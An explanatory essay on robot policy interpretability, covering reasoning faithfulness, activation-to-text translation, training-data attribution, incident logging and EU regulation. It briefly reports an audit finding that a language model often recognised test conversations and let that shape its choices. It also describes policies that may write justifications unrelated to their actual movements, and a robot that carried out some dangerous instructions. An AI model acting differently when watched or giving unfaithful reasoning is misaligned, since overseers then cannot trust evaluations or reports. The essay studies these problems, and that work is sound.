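Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, give a strict definition of faithfulness. With o for what the policy senses, z for its written reasoning and a for its movement, a policy that reasons first can be written as

p(a, z | o) = p(z | o) × p(a | z, o).

Because o appears in the last term, the policy can compute its movement directly from the camera images and ignore the text z. The strict definition requires the movement to depend on the text alone, so that the last term becomes p(a | z), and each step of the reasoning to depend only on the step before. Under this definition, if someone overwrites "keep to the lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right even if the cameras clearly show a straight road.

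This standard is testable, but an arm could hardly meet it and still do its job. "Pick up the can" does not give the can's position to the nearest centimetre, so the arm has to get that from the cameras. It is more useful to require that the text control the choices it is meant to explain. The subtask text in π0.5 does this by design, since the person's request reaches the arms only through that text.

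Programmers who cannot alter the text can at least check it for consistency. Foutter and colleagues do this for driving by checking whether the description fits the scene, the justification fits the description, the chosen manoeuvre fits the justification, and the path fits both the manoeuvre and the justification. A passage that fails any check cannot be faithful in the strict sense, but one that passes them all still might not be, because a policy could choose a movement first and then write a sensible justification for it. *Do What You Say* (2025) focuses on the last check and measures how far the results of a robot's movements differ from its written plan.

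They also compared two versions of a driving model on 200 scenes and found that further training had often improved the predicted path even where the written reasoning had stayed the same or got worse.

### Explanations from controller code

Explanations produced afterwards have a longer history. In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (2017), Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah described an early system that answered questions such as when the robot would take an action or why it had not. Programmers marked the relevant functions in the controller's code and supplied a list of yes-or-no conditions, each with a descriptive phrase. The system recorded which functions ran under which conditions. To answer a question, it looked for the shortest combination of conditions that matched the situations in question, then put their phrases into a sentence.

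Suppose the workshop supplies two conditions, "the gripper is over the basket" and "a red mug is in view". If the record shows that the arm lets go whenever it is over the basket, whether or not a red mug is in view, the robot leaves the mug out of its answer and says, "I let go when the gripper is over the basket." If the arm also lets go elsewhere whenever the mug is in view, the answer becomes "I let go when the gripper is over the basket or a red mug is in view."

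That second sentence would be very useful to a programmer, but the system can produce it only if somebody has put red mugs on the list. The method also worked on controllers that had learned by trial and error, including neural networks, because it needs only a record of situations and actions. For the same reason, its answers summarise a controller's behaviour but do not describe the calculation behind it.

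Today a language model could write such explanations from a log without a list of fixed phrases. But it could also add a plausible reason that the log does not support, so programmers would need to check each claim against the log.

### Translating activations into text

Some of what a model has learned may also never appear in anything it writes, so some newer tools try to translate its activations directly into words. In one approach, researchers feed the activations into a second language model in place of ordinary words, and train it to answer questions about them using cases where the answer is already known. Unlike a probe, this second model can take an open question, such as what the robot is about to do, and its answer might mention the red mug even if the question didn't.

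A second model that translates the robot's activations into words has the same weakness that Hewitt and Liang found in powerful probes. It has learned a great deal about the world, so it may guess what a robot in a kitchen is doing instead of reading it from the activations, and a fluent guess looks just like a correct translation. Programmers can test the second model by planting a fact and asking about it. They can also edit the activations that the translation describes and see whether the robot's behaviour changes accordingly.

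Anthropic already uses readouts of internal states when it audits its language models. As described in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test conversation, and a judge then scores from 1 to 10 how strongly the readouts connect an internal state to something the model does. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of conversations scored at least 6 for the model treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a choice. This figure, cheema objects, doesn't show how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed.

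Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that translating internal activity into text is proving practical, and that the company runs monitors based on such tools in production. It does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Robots pose an additional problem because an action expert may never have had to produce a word. A backbone's activations have some connection to words, since its network learned to handle language. To train a translator for the action expert, programmers would need many examples of its activations paired with accurate descriptions of the movements, and somebody would first have to put those movements into words.

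### Robots without words

Many policies cannot report anything. The diffusion policies that learned to grasp a cup, for example, output only movements. Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* describes a test in which MolmoAct2 received 100 dangerous instructions and carried out six. MolmoAct2 cannot refuse in words, so nobody can tell whether it was avoiding harm or just failing in the other 94 trials. Its low count therefore doesn't show that it is the safest of the three models tested. Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that suggests that even a robot that writes fluently may have skills that are hard to describe.

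Reports are more useful for goals than for movements. A person who reads "pick up the bleach" can stop the arm before it reaches the bottle, without knowing how the arm would have gripped it. When the policy acts on the text, people can also use the text to correct the policy. Trinh and colleagues recount that in the original work on embodied chain-of-thought, human feedback on the written reasoning, applied once per rollout, raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

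A report also gives programmers something specific to test. If the workshop's arm answers that it lets go over the basket, they can move the basket and see where the arm lets go. Even an unfaithful report can be useful as an alarm. If the text reads "holding the can" while the gripper's sensors register nothing between the fingers, the software can stop the arm at once, and the programmers can then find out whether the text or the sensors are wrong.

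## Can a behaviour be traced to the data that taught it?

In April 2026, Physical Intelligence showed a robot controlled by its model π0.7 loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. When told only to load the potato, the robot made a few false starts and did only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, with commands such as "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues searched the model's training data to find out where it had learned what an air fryer is.

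After a lot of searching, the researchers found two recordings, made in a home, of a robot closing an air fryer, and some recordings of another robot arm in the public dataset DROID. They write that these look quite different from what their own robot did, which suggests to them that it combined skills from several sources. They think its knowledge of air fryers probably came from both robot recordings and web pretraining.

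The DROID recordings may be closer to the task than this suggests. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes the published clip, in which the arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside. The test involves most of the same steps, with a sweet potato instead of a bottle. The robot may therefore have been recalling a similar example rather than putting together a new skill.

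In their technical report, Ai and colleagues concede that with so much data it is hard to tell which tasks are really new to the robot, because a related skill may appear under a different label or in passing while a robot does something else. They argue that recombining familiar pieces is the essence of this kind of generalization, and that the practical consequences are similar either way. That is reasonable from a user's point of view, but a programmer who wants to correct a bad habit needs to know which pieces the robot combined. Watching the clips can't show this, because it doesn't reveal whether the robot would have failed without them.

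### What changes without one demonstration?

Data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. The most direct method is to leave out one example, train again and compare the results. Doing this for each of the workshop's 200 demonstrations would mean training 200 more policies. Influence functions estimate the same differences without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them to modern machine learning in 2017.

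Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, give the formula in a form that suits robots. Let z be a training example, ℓ(z) the network's error on it, and f a number that describes the behaviour of interest. If the training procedure gives z slightly more importance, f changes at the rate

Ψ(z) = −∇f ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

Removing z from a set of n examples changes f by about −Ψ(z)/n.

∇ gives a list of slopes, one for each weight, showing how fast a quantity rises as that weight increases. So ∇ℓ(z) describes how the weights affect the error on this example, and ∇f describes how they affect the behaviour. H describes how the average error on all the training data curves as the weights change. Where it curves steeply, changing the weights would quickly raise the average error, so one example can shift them only a little. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for this by making the estimated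 effect smaller. The minus sign reflects that training moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error.

For example, suppose a robot arm learns only one weight, θ, the distance at which it lets go of a can. In nine demonstrations a person lets go at 20 centimetres, and in one at 30. If the error on each demonstration is half the squared difference between θ and the demonstrated distance, training sets θ to the average, 21 centimetres.

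For the odd demonstration, the slope of the error is 21 − 30 = −9, and the curvature H is 1. The behaviour f is θ itself, so its slope is also 1. This gives Ψ = −(1 × 1 × −9) = 9. The formula therefore predicts that removing the demonstration will shift the release point by −9/10, or 0.9 centimetres to the left. When the programmers remove it, the average drops from 21 to 20, a shift of 1.0.

The prediction is slightly too small because it treats each remaining demonstration as a tenth of the data, when each is now a ninth. In this example the predicted shift is always (n − 1)/n of the true one, so with 200 demonstrations it would be half a percent too small. The error is harder to predict for a neural network because the curvature changes as the weights change. H also has a row and a column for every weight, so for a network with a billion weights it contains a billion billion numbers, and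 researchers have to use compressed approximations.

### From single movements to a finished task

Programmers usually want to explain why a robot succeeded or failed, but the training error measures only single movements. Success depends on a long chain of movements, each of which changes what the cameras see next. A slightly crooked grasp may barely increase the training error but still make the can slip ten seconds later. To apply the formula to the success rate, programmers would also seem to need equations for how cans and grippers behave, because the formula requires the slope of the success rate with respect to the weights.

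Agia and colleagues get around this with a step borrowed from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The probability of a rollout is the product of the probability that the policy chooses each movement and the probability that the world responds as it did. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Only the policy's terms depend on the weights, so the terms for the world's response add nothing to the slope.

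The programmers therefore only need to run the robot a number of times and set R to 1 for each success and −1 for each failure. With T for the number of steps in a rollout, a demonstration's influence on performance is the average over rollouts of

(R/T) × the sum of Ψ(movement, moment).

The sum pairs every movement in the rollout with every moment in the demonstration, and each Ψ measures how much that moment affected the probability of that movement. A demonstration's score rises if it made the movements in successful rollouts more likely, and falls if it made those in failed rollouts more likely. If a demonstration's sum divided by T is 1 for a successful rollout and 3 for a failed one, its score is (1 − 3)/2 = −1, so the arm should do better without it.

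One experiment with a real arm closely resembles the problem of the basket that never moved. The arm had to take a book off a shelf, pulling it out horizontally or, if another book was stacked on top, vertically. In the demonstrations, each motion appeared more often with one background colour. The trained policy succeeded in only 11 of 25 trials against a white background, because it often pulled horizontally even when there was another book on top, and the upper book fell. The researchers then used the influence scores to choose which demonstrations to keep, and a new policy trained on those succeeded in 21 of 25.

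The scores identified horizontal pulls against a white background as harmful, although nobody had specified that colour mattered. A rival method, which learns to distinguish failed rollouts from successful ones, seems to have attributed the failures to the stacked book. The book was present in the failed rollouts, but the background caused the policy's errors.

In another experiment, the arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and the rest picked it up. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which the cameras could not see, so that sliding became unreliable. The policy slid the bin in every trial and never succeeded. A new policy trained on demonstrations chosen by influence succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials. Because the first policy had no successful rollouts, the influence scores came entirely from tracing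 failures to the demonstrations behind them.

These results are good evidence about groups of demonstrations, because the researchers retrained the policy and its behaviour changed as the scores implied, but they don't show that any single demonstration's score is accurate. Some tasks also have few demonstrations that stand out from the rest. On one simulated task, about 15% of the data was enough for the best performance, while on another, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

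Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, presents the method as a way to interpret policies as well as improve them. A programmer could start from a failure and get a ranked list of recordings to watch, but someone would still have to notice what the harmful recordings had in common. In the bookshelf experiment, the researchers knew what to look for because they had built the link to the background colour into the data.

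### Larger datasets and models

*DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding useful recordings in robotics laboratories' large existing collections. The method gives each example a score, then predicts how well a policy trained on any part of a dataset would perform by adding up the scores of the examples in that part.

One way to find the scores is to train many policies on random subsets of the recordings. Suppose policies trained on recordings A and B succeed 70% of the time, those trained on A and C 40%, and those trained on B and C 50%. The scores that add up to these rates are 30 for A, 40 for B and 10 for C. Large policies take too long to train repeatedly, so for these Dass and colleagues work back through every training step to calculate how the final result would change if each example counted slightly more or less.

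They also avoid rollouts, measuring the policy's error on a few held-out demonstrations of the target task instead of counting successes. They acknowledge that this error, which scores single movements, is a noisy guide to whether the policy will succeed at the task. But in a test on one simulated task, choosing data this way led to only slightly less success than choosing it with actual rollouts. They then selected recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a collection from many laboratories, and improved policies for several real tasks, including one with a type of robot that appeared nowhere in the collection.

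The effect of one moment in a recording was often too small to measure, because training uses each moment only a few times. Dass and colleagues therefore scored longer stretches of movement or, for the largest collection, whole recordings. Their scores cannot identify the exact moment in a recording that taught a robot something.

*ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps CUPID's approach but reduces the computation enough to use it on π0, a VLA with billions of weights. The slopes for a layer's weights come from multiplying two much shorter lists. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million slopes, but the two lists contain only 1,000 numbers each. *ATHENA* compresses the lists before multiplying them, and keeps only the main directions of H. For 50 simulated tasks, this cut the computation from about 8,055 GPU-hours to 25.7.

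| | CUPID | DataMIL | ATHENA |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it judges a policy | Successes and failures in rollouts | Error on held-out demonstrations | Successes and failures in rollouts |
| Models | Small policies for single tasks | Small policies and Octo, a general robot policy | π0 |
| Data scored | Up to 300 demonstrations per task | Up to 24 datasets from different laboratories | 2,500 demonstrations of 50 tasks |
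| Cost | About as much as training the policy | Several times as much as training on all the data | 25.7 GPU-hours for 50 tasks |

Filtering demonstrations by a single ranking across 50 tasks might remove nearly all of the demonstrations for some tasks. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues rank each demonstration separately by its effect on its own task and its effect on the others, then combine the two ranks. With half of the demonstrations, π0 succeeded in 43.4% of simulated trials, the same as with all of them. In scenes with random variations, it succeeded in 17.3% of trials with half of the demonstrations and 15.4% with all of them.

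Removing demonstrations at random also improved results somewhat in the simulator, so these figures alone do not show that the scores are a good guide to which ones to remove. The trials on real robots are better evidence. Across six tasks and 150 trials, π0 succeeded 68% of the time when trained on the two thirds of the demonstrations that ATHENA chose, 60% when trained on all of them, and 50% when trained on a random two thirds. The lead over the full dataset could be due to chance, but the lead over random removal probably is not.

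The demonstrations in the simulated experiment total 9.3 hours. If computing time grew in proportion to the amount of data, scoring the 400 hours of household recordings used for π0.5 would take about 1,100 GPU-hours, which a robotics company could easily afford. It is less certain that the scores would mean much, because Xu and colleagues tested their method only on fine-tuning data and caution that such estimates may not carry over to robot pretraining, where the data are more varied. Rollouts would also cost far more on physical robots than in a simulator.

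### Similar recordings and causes

The search for air fryers in π0.7's training data found recordings that resemble the test. That resemblance is a reason to suspect that the recordings mattered, but not evidence that the robot needed them.

Dass and colleagues found that the most helpful and the most harmful recordings typically look alike and often come from the same dataset or type of robot. They suggest that similar situations can call for quite different movements, so one recording moves the policy closer to the target behaviour while a similar one moves it further away. Many of the recordings that helped the new type of robot looked quite unlike its task. A programmer who searched by appearance would have collected some harmful recordings and missed some useful ones.

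If a policy works as a lookup table, it logs which demonstration each movement came from. For other policies, the decisive test is to retrain without the suspected recordings and check whether the behaviour changes. Having less data can itself change performance, so the comparison should include a policy trained with the same number of randomly chosen recordings removed instead. Training also involves chance, so two policies trained on identical data can differ, and one run of each may not be enough.

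Ai and colleagues ran a similar comparison by training one version of π0.7 without the fifth of their data with the most varied tasks, and another without a random fifth. They tested both on short tasks for which they had collected no data, chosen from a set that included scooping rice into a cooker and wiping headphones. The version without the varied data did much worse than the other, which still did well. So the variety of tasks in the data helped the robot do new ones. But like the similar test of π0.5, this one does not show which recordings taught a particular skill.

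For the air fryer, the equivalent test would be to remove the two home recordings and the DROID recordings of air fryers, retrain the model, and coach the robot through the task as before. If the robot still loaded the sweet potato, those recordings were unnecessary. If it failed, but succeeded with a model trained without a few random recordings instead, The Decoder's suspicion would be largely right. The test is hard to carry out because it requires retraining a model with five billion weights to check the effect of a few clips.

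### Following knowledge back to the web

The backbone of π0.7 began as Google's Gemma 3. Google has released the model's weights but not its training data. Its technical report describes the data in general terms and says that the version with 4 billion weights was trained on 4 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text or image. Physical Intelligence could search its own recordings for air fryers, but people outside Google cannot search the web pages and photographs that Gemma was trained on.

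In some runs, including the fully autonomous ones, the robot also used a second network, with 14 billion weights, that supplied pictures of what the scene should look like after each step. That network was itself pretrained on web data, so some of what the robot seemed to have learned about air fryers may never have been in π0.7's weights. In the coached runs, the person supplied the order of the steps.

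CUPID, DataMIL and ATHENA examine only robot data, but researchers have applied attribution to the text used to pretrain language models. In 2024, Chang and colleagues searched more than 160 billion tokens of pretraining text, about a twenty-fifth of the amount used for Gemma, for passages that influenced a model with 8 billion weights. Their method was best at finding passages that affected the model's answers, but an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the relevant fact. So even when a model repeats a fact, the text that most influenced its answer may not be the text that states the fact.

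Doing the same for a robot would be even harder. A web photograph affects the robot's movements only through the later rounds of training, which may have strengthened or overwritten its effect. The influence formula above describes a single round of training in which all the examples are present at once. Programmers would have to extend it to cover every later round, which they could do only if the developers had kept the data and weights from each one.

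Even with perfect records, a skill may have no single source. One reason is that many examples can teach the same thing. The web contains many pictures of air fryers, and removing any one of them would presumably change nothing, although removing all of them might leave the robot unable to recognise one. Adding up the scores of individual examples can greatly underestimate their combined effect, as the arm with ten demonstrations shows. The formula predicts that removing one of the nine demonstrations at 20 centimetres moves the release point by 0.1 centimetres, so the predictions for all nine add up to 0.9 centimetres. But if the programmers remove all nine, only the demonstration at 30 centimetres is left, and the release point moves by 9 centimetres.

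In *TUCO*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) address a related weakness in CUPID, which ranks demonstrations one by one and so can keep several that have the same effect while discarding one that adds something new. They instead record how each demonstration affects each rollout, and favour demonstrations whose effects differ from those already chosen. They used this method to select simulated demonstrations for training alongside real ones. On three real tasks, success rates were 35 to 80 percentage points higher than when they used all the simulated demonstrations.

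Skills can also depend on a combination of sources. Suppose that loading an air fryer requires the robot to pull out drawers, which it learned from recordings of kitchens, and to recognise an air fryer, which it learned from photographs on the web. With both sources, it succeeds in 80% of trials, but if either is missing, it always fails. If each source is credited with the drop caused by leaving it out, the credit totals 160 percentage points for a success rate of 80%. A rule could split the credit evenly, but the split would be a convention. DataMIL's scores cannot describe this case because they add up.

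Programmers can often get rid of a behaviour without working out how much each piece of training data contributed to it. If they find one set of recordings whose removal stops the robot from pulling books out from under other books, they can leave those recordings out, even if a thousand web pages also contributed.

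## What records of learning would be needed?

Programmers can trace a behaviour to its data only if somebody kept the data. If they suspect that one recording caused the behaviour, they need to know which recordings they used before they can retrain the robot without it. The questions people will ask when something goes wrong are a good starting point for deciding what to keep.

### A can on the bench

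Suppose the workshop's arm has worked well for months, even when people moved the basket. On Monday, the programmers retrain it from scratch on the same 200 demonstrations, using a tidied version of their training code. They test it 50 times with the basket at its usual 60 centimetres, and it succeeds every time. On Tuesday, somebody moves the basket to 90 centimetres. The arm picks up a can, carries it to the right and drops it on the bench, well short of the basket.

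The programmers have four questions, and each calls for different records:

| Question | Records to keep |
|---|---|
| What happened in this run? | Camera images, joint and gripper readings, instruction, model version, commands to the motors, human overrides |
| What changed at the last update? | The checkpoints from before and after, and test results for both |
| How did the programmers train the arm? | Training code, settings, starting weights, order of the data, random seeds |
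| What taught it? | The demonstrations, their sources and labels, and what the filters removed |

The programmers start with Tuesday's run. The camera images show the basket at 90 centimetres, so the camera had not frozen on an old view. The command log shows that the software opened the gripper at 68 centimetres, and the joint readings agree, so the can did not slip. Nobody had taken over the controls. The arm was running Monday's version of the network.

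The programmers would need the images to rule out a camera fault, and the commands to tell whether the robot released an object or let it slip. The log would also need to include overrides, because otherwise the programmers might blame the network for a movement that a person had made. Without a record of the network's version, they might examine the wrong network.

Next, the programmers load the previous checkpoint and give it Tuesday's images. The old network lets go at 90 centimetres, so the update probably changed the behaviour. The replay shows only how the old network responds to each recorded moment. The old network would have moved the arm differently, and the cameras would then have recorded different images, so the programmers also run it on the bench. If they had overwritten the old checkpoint, their only evidence that the arm used to cope with a moved basket would be people's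 memories.

The list of training data is the same for both versions, so new demonstrations cannot be the cause. The settings differ in one line. The old code measured distances in centimetres, and the new code measures them in metres. As in the earlier two-weight network, this change alone can turn an arm that follows the basket into one that mostly ignores it. The programmers change the line back and retrain, and the arm lets go at 90 centimetres again.

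The basket never moved in any of the demonstrations, so the old arm followed it only by luck. Programmers who checked only the settings would just restore that arm. If they also watched the recordings, they would know to make new ones with the basket in other places.

The programmers also need a list of discarded recordings. A filter that keeps only short, successful recordings, like the one used for π0.5, could remove every demonstration in which a person had to reach for a distant basket. Someone who saw only the remaining recordings might conclude that nobody had made any.

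Random seeds are the starting values from which software generates its random choices, such as the order of the training examples. With the same seeds, programmers can repeat those choices, but they may still not get identical weights. Computers round the result of each addition, and processors working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, which can change the total. In a common number format, for example, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Small rounding differences can grow over thousands of training steps, so programmers should keep the checkpoint as well as a record of how it was made.

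### Comparing two checkpoints

Subtracting one checkpoint's weights from another's shows which weights changed, but not what the robot now does differently. In the small network for mugs and bowls, changing one weight altered both grips, while changing both weights could alter the grip for mugs alone.

It is more useful to give both checkpoints the same inputs and look for the largest differences in their outputs. Here is where the workshop's two arms let go:

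| Basket at | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 60 cm | 60.0 cm | 60.0 cm |
| 70 cm | 70.0 cm | 62.6 cm |
| 90 cm | 90.0 cm | 67.9 cm |

The programmers ran all 50 of their tests on Monday at 60 centimetres, the only distance where the two versions agree. Comparing versions therefore requires scenes unlike those in the demonstrations. Records of past incidents are a good source of such scenes, and the workshop could add Tuesday's images to a permanent set that every new version must handle before anyone installs it.

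Programmers can also compare what two checkpoints encode by fitting a new probe to each. A probe fitted to the earlier checkpoint may fail on the later one even if the information is still there, because training can move that information to a different direction in the activations.

### How much storage would this take?

Three cameras that each produce 5 megabits a second together produce 1.875 megabytes a second, or 6.75 gigabytes (GB) an hour. The motor commands take up almost no space by comparison.

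Activations take more storage. Suppose an action expert has 18 layers and plans 50 movements at a time, with 1,024 two-byte values for each movement in each layer. One set of activations is 18 × 50 × 1,024 × 2 bytes, or about 1.8 MB. Assuming two sets a second, the record would grow by about 13 GB an hour. But π0.5 computes each block of movements in ten steps, with new activations at each step, so a full record of an action expert that worked this way would take ten times as much. The backbone's activations would add to this.

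| Record | Assumptions | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Motor commands | 19 four-byte numbers, 50 times a second | 0.014 GB an hour |
| Images as the network receives them | Three of 224 × 224 pixels, uncompressed, twice a second | 3.3 GB an hour |
| Camera video | Three cameras at 5 Mbit/s | 6.75 GB an hour |
| Action-expert activations, one step | As above | 13 GB an hour |
| Action-expert activations, all ten steps | As above | 133 GB an hour |
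| One checkpoint the size of π0.7 | 4.86 billion two-byte weights | 9.7 GB |

Programmers can save most of this storage space by keeping only what they need to recompute the activations. If they have the checkpoint, the network's exact inputs and the random noise the action expert started from, they can run the network again and get the activations for any moment, apart from small rounding differences. Ordinary video is not quite accurate enough for this because compression changes the pixels. But the network uses only a few small images a second, so storing those without compression takes less space than the video. The workshop would still want the video to see what happened between the network's decisions.

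An arm that works 2,000 hours a year would produce 13.5 terabytes of video, which fits on one large hard disk. Training records are also affordable to store. π0.5 took 360,000 training steps over its two main stages. If a company saved a checkpoint the size of π0.7 every 1,000 steps over a run of that length, the 360 checkpoints would take up 3.5 terabytes. To resume training from any of them, it would also have to save the running averages that the training procedure keeps for each weight, which could make the total several times larger.

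If a backbone's developer has not released the web data used to train it, as with π0.7, a robotics company can record the backbone's name and version and keep a copy of its weights, but its record of training data can cover only the data used in later training.

### Black boxes and robots that search their logs

Winfield and Jirotka argued in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017) that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously record its sensor readings and relevant internal states. They considered this critical to finding out how and why a robot caused an accident. Winfield told The Guardian that without an internal log it would be "more or less impossible to tell what happened" (quoted in Futurism's *Experts Want Robots to Have an “Ethical Black Box”*).

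According to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), a project called RoboTIPS built and tested such recorders for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO, and then drafted an open standard. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues, who worked on the project, treat the recorder's data as one part of a wider investigation. In the workshop, such a recorder could settle most questions about Tuesday's run. It would help with Monday's retraining, which happened on another computer, only if it also recorded which checkpoint the arm was using.

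IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, covers transparency more generally and defines levels of it from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. A user may need a simple explanation of what the robot is doing, while an investigator needs detailed logs. IEEE designed the levels to be testable, so a company buying robots could specify one in a contract.

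The online service openEASE, developed at the University of Bremen, stores richer records that its developers call episodic memories. Each one combines raw data, such as images and arm positions, with symbolic descriptions of what the robot was doing and why. Researchers can ask, for example, where the robot stood when it picked up a cup. The descriptions are easiest to produce when a robot follows a plan that a programmer wrote, because the software can note each step as the robot reaches it. A VLA has no such plan, so unless it writes out its subtasks, as π0.5 does, a person or another model has to add the descriptions afterwards and may get them wrong.

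The CoBots, wheeled robots that ran errands at Carnegie Mellon University, could search their own logs. *Interpretability of a Service Robot* (Perera and Veloso, 2018) describes how the robots recorded every message that passed between their software modules, on more than 50 topics, 60 times a second. Some messages concerned movement and hardware, such as position and battery voltage. Others concerned the current task and the expected time to completion, or contacts with people, such as button presses and recognised speech.

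To answer a question, the robot turned it into an operation on the log and a set of filters. "What was the farthest you had to travel while delivering a book?" became

MAX(quantity = distance, taskID = delivery, object = book).

Other operations could find a minimum, average or total, count matching records, or check whether any existed. When the robot had no stored meaning for a phrase, it asked the user and stored the answer. Perera and Veloso tested this on 133 questions from 20 people. They counted each time the robot had to ask as an error. The robot began with no stored phrases and soon made fewer errors. By the end, it handled at least five of every seven questions without asking or making a mistake.

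They also proposed "checkable answers", which show the calculation behind a result. This makes the CoBots' answers more trustworthy than a reason a language model makes up, because a person can repeat the search. But the test covered only questions about time and distance. If the workshop's arm kept a similar log, with a field for where each can landed, it could report how many cans it had dropped since Monday, but not that the unit of distance had caused the drops, because no message recorded while it was working contained that fact.

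### What European law requires

The main EU law for robots in factories is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. The other relevant law is the AI Act of 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. As of December 2026, none of the logging duties below applies yet.

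| Law | Record | Minimum time | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Evidence of changes to installed software or its configuration | None stated | Updates |
| Machinery Regulation | Versions of safety software uploaded after sale, and related interventions | 5 years | Updates |
| Machinery Regulation | Safety-related decisions of machines with "self-evolving behaviour" | 1 year | Operation |
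| Machinery Regulation | Technical documentation | 10 years | Design and testing |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs of events (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | 6 months | Operation |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation (Articles 11 and 18, Annex IV) | 10 years | Design and training |

The technical documentation comes closest to a record of learning. If sensor data control an autonomous machine's safety-related operations, the Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to describe, where appropriate, the data and the development, testing and validation processes. Annex IV of the AI Act goes further, requiring information on where the training data came from, how the developers selected, labelled and cleaned them, and how they used models trained by others. Both laws require descriptions, but neither requires a company to keep every demonstration, random seed and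 intermediate checkpoint.

The logs required by the Machinery Regulation also mainly cover safety. The workshop might have to keep detailed records of a network that stops the arm when a person comes too close, but very few of the network that decides where to let go of a can, because that network usually has no safety function. The duty to collect evidence of software changes is broader, but this evidence need not show that the programmers' training code had switched to metres, even though it would show that they installed something new on Monday.

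Some of the Regulation's wording is hard to apply to learned skills. A national authority can ask for the "source code or programming logic" of safety software if it needs this to check that a machine complies. The Regulation defines source code as the currently installed version of a product's software, written in a programming language so that humans can understand it. This covers the code that runs a network on the machine, but not a file of weights or training code that stays on another computer. An authority could therefore receive all the source code without the weights, which determine what the network does.

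It is also unclear which machines count as having self-evolving behaviour. Safety systems that have it and use machine learning need an assessment by an outside body, as well as the one-year record of decisions. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, exclude software that cannot learn or evolve and that programmers wrote only to carry out certain automated functions. A network that stops learning before it goes on sale does not clearly fit either description. One testing and certification company, Intertek (2025), interprets the definition as depending on a system's capabilities and not only on when it learned, so training before deployment would not by itself exclude a system.

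Official guidance has not settled which records are needed. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an expert group met on 5 November 2026 and endorsed the first chapters of the European Commission's guide, including one on software changes and tracing logs. The editors had not yet agreed on the drafts about AI-based safety functions. The Commission's guide will not be legally binding.

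The Digital Omnibus moved machinery such as robots to a part of the AI Act where most of the high-risk rules, including those on logs and documentation, do not apply directly. The Commission must instead add requirements that reflect those rules to the Machinery Regulation, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 what the Digital Omnibus on AI changes* points out that the practical effect depends on what the Commission writes.

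Two exclusions could matter to robot developers. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A laboratory can therefore discard the records of an experimental policy, but a company that later sells the policy as part of a high-risk system will have to document the policy's development. The Machinery Regulation also excludes many household appliances covered by other EU product laws, so it may not cover some home robots.

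### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Records that help investigators can harm other people. Three cameras running all day on a household robot would record far more of a family's life than anyone needs to explain a dropped can. The maker could have the robot overwrite its video every half hour unless something goes wrong, which would leave about 3.4 GB on the robot at any time. But this only works if somebody or something notices the problem within half an hour. A robot that slowly becomes rougher with the crockery might never trigger a save.

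Training data raise a similar conflict. If a family asks a company to delete the recordings it made in their kitchen, the company may have to comply, and then it can no longer repeat the training exactly. Deletion also does not remove what the robot learned from the recordings. The company can at least note how many recordings it deleted and which versions of the robot it had trained on them.

Companies also have commercial reasons to keep records secret, since a competitor could use a complete set to build the same robot. The Machinery Regulation protects trade secrets unless disclosure is in the public interest. It also limits the use of tracing logs to demonstrating compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The provision does not give the robot's owner, or someone the robot has injured, access to the logs.

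A company can make its records harder to falsify without publishing them. Software can reduce a file of any size to a short code, called a cryptographic hash, that changes if anyone alters the file. If the workshop gave an outsider the hashes of its weights and recordings on Monday, an investigator could later check whether the files had changed. The hashes would not show whether the workshop had listed all its recordings.

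For most companies, storing the records would probably cost less than organizing them. Somebody has to link each installed version to its checkpoint, settings and data, and label the recordings consistently enough for other people to find them. Otherwise, even a company that has kept all its recordings may face a long search, as Physical Intelligence did with air fryers.

### Why a complete record is not enough

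If the workshop had kept a complete record of the training, including every random seed, another team could use it to reproduce the arm's weights exactly or very nearly. But the team still wouldn't know any more about how the arm behaves when the basket moves.

Anyone can calculate from the record (the 200 demonstrations, the training code and the unit of distance) that the new arm will let go at 68 centimetres when the basket is at 90. But the number 68 isn't in the files, so somebody has to think of asking about a basket at 90 and then do the calculation. This takes a minute on paper for a network with two weights, but when there are billions, the practical way to do it is to run the network, which means testing it.

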